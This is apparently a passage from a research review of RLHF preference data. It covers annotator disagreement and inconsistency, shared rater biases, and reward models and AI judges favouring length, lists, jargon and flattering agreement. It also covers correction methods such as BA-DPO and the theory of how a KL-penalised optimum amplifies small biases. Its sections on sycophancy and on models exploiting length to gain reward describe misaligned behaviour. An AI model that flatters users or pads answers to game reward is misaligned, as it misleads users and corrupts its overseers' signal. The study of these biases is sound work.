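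| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | A method for finding primes, offered for a different problem | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement involved an underspecified task or a difference of style. Only the last row resembles ordinary label noise, and even there two annotators may both notice a mistake but disagree about how much it matters. The strength of the preferences also suggests that much of the disagreement isn't noise. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses, whereas careless mistakes on nearly tied responses would mostly produce slight preferences.

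However, Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts. If an annotator picks the wrong response by mistake and one response is much longer than the other, the pair will look like a disagreement about verbosity. A better test would be whether the same annotator keeps choosing the shorter answer, which would suggest a preference for brevity rather than a mistake. The three coders also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for identical sets of causes. The individual percentages are therefore rough, but it would be wrong to treat the 39% and 24% as error rates.

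### Reward models and AI judges on divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses very different scores when people agree on which is better and similar scores when they are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on each dataset and measured the score gaps on 500 held-out pairs. One model, trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings, had an average gap of 1.57 on pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice and 0.86 where most annotators had called a tie. On pairs with significant preferences in both directions, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for clear wins than to the gap for ties.

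The team also tried using narrow gaps to detect pairs on which annotators disagreed. They measured success by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen pair with disagreement ranks above a randomly chosen pair with agreement. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label, instead of the majority label, narrowed the gaps but did not improve detection.

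Reward models worked better when they predicted a spread as well as an average for each response, treating its reward as a bell-shaped distribution. A difference below 0.5 between the two responses' rewards counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted shares of these labels to the shares that annotators gave. AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting people's choices. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 ratings reached 0.648, but about a third of the time that model would still rank a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one that split them.

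AI judges chose a winner about as often when people were divided as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models. On MultiPref, it chose a winner for 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed, 76.0% of those where they were most divided, and 42.6% of those that most people had called a tie. The corresponding figures for HelpSteer2 were 64.6%, 65.0% and 51.9%.

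The judge also favoured certain kinds of response on questions that divided people. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. On underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user what they meant. A developer who trains a model to ask for clarification could see the model's benchmark score fall. Zhang and colleagues also picked out the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In 21 of them, the responses differed over whether to comply, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. A dataset labelled by a single AI judge may have the same problem, with no second label to show that people would have disagreed.

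### The same person, asked twice

If disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, facts about those people should help to predict it. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and recorded their age, education, politics, moral values and experience of online abuse. These traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues consider the effect of traits small but systematic, and note that most of the variation in their design lies between prompts. Some of the unexplained variance may come from differences they did not measure, and some from people who would have answered differently on another day.

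*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of this with preference pairs, in which ten people compared responses and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first preference had been slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Ten people are too few to establish a general rate, but the result affects how to interpret agreement between people. If answers vary independently from one occasion to the next, people cannot on average agree with each other more often than with themselves, so two people who agree on 68% of such pairs might have the same taste.

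Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They used a model that converts texts into vectors to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They counted a pair as conflicting when its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs conflicted (19.9%), and in PluriHarms 240 of 673 did (35.7%).

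In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were identical. One person scored the same reply to the prompt "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues read all 44 and classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give without holding an opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave when researchers asked again.

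Another 14 cases (32%) were what the team calls constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the user's words. The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

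### How far to trust the inconsistency figures

The three scores for "Hello" are hard to explain by any preference. The percentages are less convincing, partly because of how PRISM collected its ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, then two answers from their favourite model at each later turn. Two ratings under the same prompt may therefore belong to different answers, which a consistent participant could score differently. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved identical responses. Some of these may have appeared side by side, since a model can produce the same greeting twice, and in those cases the two scores do not show a change of mind over time.

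In a robustness check in the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 candidate pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, instead of 683, and 54.9% of them conflict, instead of 19.9%. They do not explain the difference. Neither rate shows how often people gave clearly different scores to identical responses, because the researchers examined only the identical items that conflicted. The 57% is also a share of 44 conflicts, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the exchange.

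The 15-point threshold also makes conflicts easy to find. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about a third will exceed it by definition. PRISM's participants moved a slider that showed no numbers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this adds some noise to each person's ratings. The noise need not change any preference, because a comparison records only the order of the answers, and someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day will still put them in the same order.

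PluriHarms is further from preference data, because its participants judged how harmful a request was and did not compare responses. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the team says that four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one pair, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, but the second asks for injuries and a slow decline. A careful rater might well score the second prompt 15 points higher, and that difference would count towards the 35.7%.

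The remaining three pairs are a better test of consistency because each makes the same request in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5.0% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24.2% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and other readers might disagree about the reactor pair, since one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output.

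Ghafouri and colleagues measured annotators' inconsistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They split the annotators at the median, so half counted as inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. The most important finding for training is that removing the inconsistent half changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

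According to the paper's appendix, the vote flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%, not 18.6%) when only the consistent half of the annotators took part. Another 11 prompts flipped when only the inconsistent half took part. Together the two counts make 18.7%, which may be the source of the headline figure. Some votes would flip with any selection of annotators. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a few votes can decide the majority, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many votes flip when a random half of the annotators is removed.

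The measure used by Ghafouri and colleagues may also capture more than consistency. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so a person who tells them apart will have more varied ratings within a theme than someone who scores everything in it near 100. This might help to explain why the consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering out the less consistent half improves a reward model, which they call an open question.

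### Inattention, noise models and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that the conflicts are mostly due to inattention, which better screening would remove. They answer that conflicts persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the items. In their analysis, demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not avoid it by recruiting a different kind of person. These findings don't rule out inattention, however, because a person can pass every attention check and still get bored with repetitive items.

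Another reply is that richer noise models can account for the inconsistency. Even the Bradley–Terry model can do so in the simplest cases, since it treats each choice as probabilistic. If a person has no preference between two responses, her labels should split evenly, and with enough labels the fitted gap between the responses' scores will be close to zero. Researchers can also add parameters for unreliable annotators or difficult items.

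Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models suit weak preferences, but object that the models do not distinguish a missing preference from one that changes with the wording. If the preference is missing, the label should be discarded, but if it changes with the wording, the question should be improved. For a reward model, the distinction matters most when the wording, or some other irrelevant feature, sways many people in the same direction.

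They propose repeating 5–8% of each person's items, preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. That is cheap enough to try, and it would measure the share of identical items that people score differently when they see them again, a figure missing from PRISM.

### Errors that annotators share

If each labeller has a 40% chance of picking the better response on a certain kind of prompt, a majority vote of three labellers will be right 35% of the time and a majority vote of 25 only 15% of the time, so adding labellers makes the result more likely to be wrong. High agreement does not rule out this problem. If 90% of labellers choose the worse response, two of them will agree 82% of the time, which is higher than any raw agreement rate in the table of datasets.

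Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse a shared error that depends on working conditions. They suggest that annotators under prolonged strain, for instance from reading disturbing material, may come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort. Let p₀ be the probability of preferring a response under normal conditions, f the fraction of labels made under strain, and δ the change in that probability that strain causes. Then

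average preference = p₀ + fδ.

The formula does not include the number of annotators. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, a pair that should split 50 to 50 will tend to split 53 to 47, and collecting more labels will only make the estimate of that 53 more precise. A test on held-out labels from the same annotators would miss the shift, as would Anthropic's comparison of two halves of its data.

Labels can also be less informative when annotators work for the same company on the same material, because their judgements may be correlated. The usual correction divides the number of annotators by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. The standard error of an even split rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points.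 A 3-point shift would then be very hard to detect, but it would still affect the reward model.

The arithmetic applies to any shared error, including one caused by an unclear instruction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested their hypothesis that strain causes such errors on data. Their values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Their planned pilot study on three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, would only check whether their measures of emotional style work. Testing whether strain is the cause would require controlled experiments or records of what each annotator had seen before each judgement, and companies generally keep such records private.

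The two versions of the reactor prompt in PluriHarms provide some measured evidence that raters' scores can shift together, though strain did not cause this shift. The version about ignoring alarms received an average harm score of 79.6, and the other received 64.7. If raters had merely been careless independently of one another, the two averages would have been about equal. Adding raters would make the measured difference more precise but would not show which score was right.

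Checking the facts can sometimes expose mistakes that adding annotators would not. Clicking on the links would have exposed the mistaken preference for dead web links in Anthropic's data, while more crowdworkers with the same habits would only have confirmed it.

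## Controlled tests for length, formatting and flattery

A preference for longer answers is harder to check than a preference for dead links. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) report that MultiPref annotators choose the longer response 73% of the time when it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. This figure is compatible with two explanations. Annotators may be rewarding length itself, or the longer answer may cover a point that the shorter one leaves out. In the second case, the labels are right and a model trained on them should write more.

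Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of other features in two ways. They can compare only responses of similar length, so that length cannot explain any remaining difference. They can also rewrite a response to change a single feature, then have people and reward models judge the two versions. For the question about eating socks, a rewriter could pad the short, correct answer to three paragraphs without adding theories. A labeller who prefers the padded version must be choosing it for its length.

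### Comparing outputs of similar length

The early result comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with labels derived from upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair under different instructions, one of which might ask for an unhelpful answer, and the instructions determine the label.

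Training made the answers longer on all three datasets. The average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the rise in proxy reward came from the added length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the average reward rose within each band, then averaged these rises, giving more weight to bands with more responses. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if the answers had stayed the same length.

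| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the label favours the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among eight responses to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains within length bands | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share, with a KL penalty three times as strong | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Wins against the base policy after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
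| Wins against the base policy after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that longer outputs explain 70–90% of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD, although the shares in their table imply a range of 73–98%. The 98% figure is the least reliable because ordinary training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contain responses from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the answers averaged only 120 tokens, and length explains about 85% of a much smaller gain.

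On Stack, length explains a little under half of the improvement in reward. Singhal and colleagues point out that the base policy's answers there were already close to the length limit, so the model had little to gain by writing more. Technical questions may also give a reward model things other than length to learn from.

For a check that did not depend on the reward model, Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a formula that knows nothing about content:

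reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared the results with the base policy's answers. A model trained on this formula won about as often as one trained on the learned reward.

Another comparison suggests that the simulated annotators were judging more than length. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses from the base policy on WebGPT and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens but won 56%, so the training must have changed something else that the annotators liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty was responsible. Repetition is the easiest way to write more, but the base policy rarely repeats itself, so the penalty may have pushed the model towards fuller description instead. Without the penalty, the win rate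 fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The labels themselves favour length only mildly. On WebGPT the longer response wins 55.7% of pairs, yet the correlation between length and reward is 0.72. Singhal and colleagues followed each training pair over several passes through the data and found that the reward model stayed close to undecided on most of them. Where it became confident it usually favoured the longer response, even when the label said otherwise. (Theory gives some reasons why training enlarges a small lean in the labels.)

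One remedy is to discard pairs until the longer response wins and loses equally often at every difference in length. The results varied widely across datasets. On Stack, a model trained with the balanced data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the base policy's, and won 57% of comparisons against the normally trained model. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy on held-out labels dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned almost nothing without length. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Perhaps the helpful responses in RLCD have other features that tend to accompany length, and a reward model that learns to reward those features will still give long answers higher scores.

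### Changing one feature at a time

Length bands do not control for formatting, jargon or tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to exaggerate one feature of a response at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, or vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

The team had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate a feature, then rewrite that version to take the feature back out, and compared the two rewrites. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would not be fair, because GPT-4o also changes other things, such as smoothing a clumsy phrase. When both responses are rewrites, these side effects cancel if they are about the same in each direction.

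For length, structure and jargon, the team used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For flattery, they generated questions that state an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. For each feature, three people judged each of the 100 pairs, and the majority view counted. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. Judging vagueness required expertise, so three of the researchers did it themselves, knowing what the study was meant to test.

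Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the same pairs with four public reward models and calculated two rates. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model gives the exaggerated version the higher score. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. The ideal skew is the rate at which people prefer the exaggerated version, which need not be 50%.

| Feature exaggerated | Reward models chose the exaggerated version | People chose it |
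|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models' largest skew, towards answers with lists, was harmless by this test, because people also nearly always chose those answers. Most people disliked padding and technical vocabulary, but the reward models slightly favoured padded answers, and jargon had almost no effect on their choices. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models.

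Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, ranging from 12.6% for structure to more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. The human majority was often unreliable, so this figure is not an error rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among their judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on that scale, or slightly less if they could also declare ties. The crowdworkers reached 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery. For these two features, the majority vote on individual pairs may be close to random, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. The overall rates in the table are more trustworthy. People chose the longer version only a third of the time, which is too far from half to be luck.

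Even a double rewrite does not isolate a feature completely. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one adds jogging, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, so it contains more information and jargon as well as more words. Anyone who preferred the short answer may have disliked the jargon rather than the length. The paper's appendix also prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the comparison for structure does not measure what it was meant to measure.

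### Where the reward models could have learned it

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs from several public datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The jargon figure shows why the raw correlation proves little. Responses with jargon won slightly more than half of the training pairs, but when the rewriting kept the rest of the answer roughly the same, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary data, technical terms probably appear more often in answers by models that know the subject, and people prefer those answers for the knowledge. A reward model trained only on the labels can't separate the effect of the jargon from that of the knowledge.

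Another possible reason for the difference is that the two sets of labels come from different sources. Only part of the Skywork collection consists of human preferences, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe all its labels that way. Of the three components they name, one is HelpSteer2, whose roughly 12,000 human-rated pairs can make up at most 15% of the total. Another comes from *OffsetBias*, in which Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) created 8,504 pairs by having language models write answers with deliberate faults. Nobody chose between those responses; the label follows from how each pair was made, with GPT-4 as a check. The 65.5% therefore describes the data the reward models learned from, not the taste of human annotators.

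### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the crowdworker's choice:

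P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum over features of effect × score),

where a feature's score is +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B does and 0 if there is no difference. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, so the 23 features capture most of what a reward model could learn from these labels.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of preference, though not always the strongest one. The effects were small, with no feature changing a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that probability. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the data "somewhat" reward agreement with the user.

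A regression on existing pairs is weaker evidence than a rewriting test. It can adjust only for the features it includes, and only as well as GPT-4 measured them. It also doesn't account for whether the user was right. If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, a good answer will match that belief, and a labeller who prefers it is doing nothing wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addressed the second problem by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate every response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In 92% of 299 examples, this grader matched the majority of three researchers on whether a response agreed inappropriately. The team applied it to pairs from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which contains comparisons by annotators in five countries.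 The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
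| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, its advantage was much larger when the user made a valid factual claim than when they made an invalid moral one, so some of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found in that dataset was probably a preference for agreement with users who were right. Chatbot Arena is more concerning because its voters favoured validation most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. These voters are the users themselves, and they may dislike being told that they treated a friend badly. This result may come from a small sample, however, since Bhattacharjee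 and colleagues report any subset with more than 100 pairs.

The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8 points) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). Differences this large between datasets suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators matter more than any general human fondness for flattery. However, none of these comparisons controls for length or quality. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable model may have been the better one.

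The rewriting test by Bharadwaj and colleagues does control for most of this. People showed no preference for flattery, choosing the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did much the same. But the AI judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Developers who use judges like these to label a dataset may introduce a preference for flattery that human labellers would not have shown.

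Sharma and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling to optimise against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, and some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased. For comparison, they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the same reward model scored. This produced more truthful responses, so without the request the reward model must sometimes have ranked a sycophantic response above a truthful one that was available.

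### Training against a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response showed the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. Training on the new pairs teaches the model to prefer the chosen response to the altered one. Adding 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

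Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, for which miscalibration fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for flattery, also within the margin. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these rises as overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the exaggerated response in each pair is always the rejected one, so the model learns to avoid the feature when it should learn to ignore it. A natural way to prevent this would be to add the feature to some of the chosen responses as well.

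OffsetBias follows the same approach on a larger scale. Park and colleagues built pairs in which the bad answer looks good. For some, they had GPT-4 answer a slightly different question from the one asked. The result was polished but didn't answer the original question, and they paired it with a plainer, correct response. For others, they had GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus write an answer with a specific flaw, such as a false fact or an omission. They then discarded pairs that were easy for existing judges.

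EvalBiasBench is a set of 80 handmade pairs in which the wrong answer has the more appealing style. Adding OffsetBias to the training of FsfairX, the reward model from the dataset audits, raised its accuracy on these pairs from 71.3% to 77.5%. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 82.4% on the pairs about length, but fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on the pairs about familiar knowledge, where the wrong answer repeats something well known instead of following the instruction.

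These percentages are based on very few examples. The benchmark counts each pair twice, once in each order, but order doesn't affect a reward model that scores one response at a time. When each pair is counted once, FsfairX went from 7 to 14 correct out of 17 on length, from 11 to 7 out of 12 on familiar knowledge, and from 57 to 62 out of 80 overall. FsfairX also improved on the larger RewardBench, from 85.8% to 89.8%, although its accuracy on the ordinary chat questions there fell from 99.4% to 97.2%.

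Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, and recommend mixing it with other data. GPT-4 wrote most of the bad responses in OffsetBias, so a reward model could do well by learning to penalize GPT-4's style. Mixing in other data does not always remove the length bias, since Skywork includes OffsetBias and the reward models trained on Skywork still chose the longer version in 60.1% of rewritten pairs.

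Some corrections adjust a reward model's scores without changing the model itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that one such correction, a probe meant to remove the influence of length, raised one reward model's correlation between length and score from 0.369 to 0.441 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that differed from the data used to fit the probe. For another model, the correlation did not change significantly (0.296 to 0.305).

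Leaderboards use a similar adjustment when they compare finished models. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues proposed a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as a predictor, and estimates what the verdicts would have been for answers of equal length. Chatbot Arena's style control, introduced the same year, applies a similar method to users' votes and also adjusts for formatting. These controls make it harder to climb a leaderboard by writing more, but they don't affect what a reward model learns from the same votes. They also remove credit for length that made an answer better.

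### Correcting one bias and leaving another

Ferrara and colleagues put the regression inside the training. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), requires the developer to name an attribute in advance, and then adds a term for it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ × (a(A) − a(B))).

Here *a* is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. Training estimates θ, the annotators' bias towards the attribute, while adjusting the language model. Suppose θ for length is 0.8 and the model does not yet favour either of two responses. Ordinary DPO would give the label a weight of 0.5 in the next update whichever response won. BA-DPO gives it a weight of 0.31 if the longer response won, since length already explains part of the win, and 0.69 if the shorter one won.

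Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref with models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO lengthened the answers by 96 and 68 tokens respectively, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so half may or may not be the right amount to remove. The team therefore also checked how well the trained model predicted annotators' choices on unseen pairs. In one set of runs with the smaller model, ordinary DPO predicted 64.0% of choices when one response was much longer but only 52.1% when the lengths were similar, so it had learned very little about what the annotators wanted apart from length. After BA-DPO the two figures were 52.6% and 51.6%, which means the correction removed the reliance on length but left the model barely better than guessing.

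Formatting is a useful second test because MultiPref's annotators favoured it as strongly as length. When only one response used Markdown (the markup for headings, lists and bold text), that response won about 73% of the time. With the smaller model, ordinary DPO was 6.6 percentage points better at predicting choices when the responses differed in this way than when they did not. BA-DPO reduced this gap to almost nothing when the developer named formatting as the attribute.

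Methods that correct only for length did not fix the formatting bias. SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each response, left a difference of 5.3 points. This is only weak evidence that formatting bias survives a length correction, because SamPO's answers were longer than those from ordinary DPO, so it did not correct length either. R-DPO, which penalises length directly, removed 77–89% of the lengthening but overshot. The trained model came to favour the shorter response and, on the formatting pairs, the one without Markdown. With R-DPO at its published strength, the share of answers with Markdown rose to 0.70, compared with 0.62 under ordinary DPO. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to formatting, a pattern that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also describes. But the 0.70 figure apparently comes from a single run in which answers had shrunk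 to 138 tokens, less than half their original length, and their quality had fallen below the base policy's.

The better evidence comes from artificial data. Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to responses from UltraFeedback and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. The base policy gave each group of names a probability of about one half. Ordinary DPO raised this to 0.96 or more for both kinds of favoured name, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift when it had a term for each bias. In one run with a term for gender only, BA-DPO removed just 28% of the gender shift, and the probability of a Black-coded name stayed at 0.99, as under ordinary DPO. The model had settled on the names of Black women, so the uncorrected racial bias also preserved most of the gender bias. The simulated annotators voted according to the same formula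 that BA-DPO fits, so its success with both terms is close to a best case. That makes the failure with one term more worrying, because real annotators have more habits than a developer is likely to list.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from the labels how much of a shared preference is bias. If every annotator favours long answers to the same degree, the votes are the same whether or not length makes those answers better, because only differences between annotators can be inferred from the labels. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the base policy. A developer can set another target, but either choice is a judgement about what a good answer looks like. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be free of it. Rewritten pairs might serve the same purpose without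 the need to find such people, since they show how far the existing annotators favour length that adds nothing.

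## Theory of how training enlarges a bias in the labels

WebGPT's labellers preferred the longer of two answers only 55.7% of the time, yet the model that Singhal and colleagues trained on those labels came to write answers more than twice as long. A slight preference in the labels can grow like this even when every step of training works as designed, because training pushes the model towards the highest reward available at an acceptable distance from the base policy, rather than towards matching how often people chose each kind of answer.

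### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the base policy's probability of giving response y, and π(y) the trained model's. RLHF maximises

sum over y of π(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where r is the reward, the second sum is the KL divergence and β is the strength of the penalty. Since r(y) equals β × log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

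−β × sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y) / (π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β))).

The products π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) do not usually sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the trained model, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore π*, as Rafailov and colleagues found.

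Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Suppose a response with a list beats an otherwise equal response without one 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this rate for lists in Skywork, though the pairs also differed in other ways. The Bradley–Terry model then gives lists a reward advantage of log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64, and training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.64/β).

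| β | Odds of a list multiplied by | Answers with a list, if the base policy's share is 50% | If the base policy's share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 66% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 78% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 608 | 99.8% | 98.5% |

Training in effect raises the labellers' odds of preferring lists to the power 1/β. If the base policy uses lists half the time and labellers prefer them in two thirds of comparisons, the trained model uses lists two thirds of the time when β is 1 and almost every time when β is 0.1.

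The calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels, that the reward model has learned from unlimited data, and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that answers with lists are otherwise no better or worse than answers without them. Training that stops early will shift the model less. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

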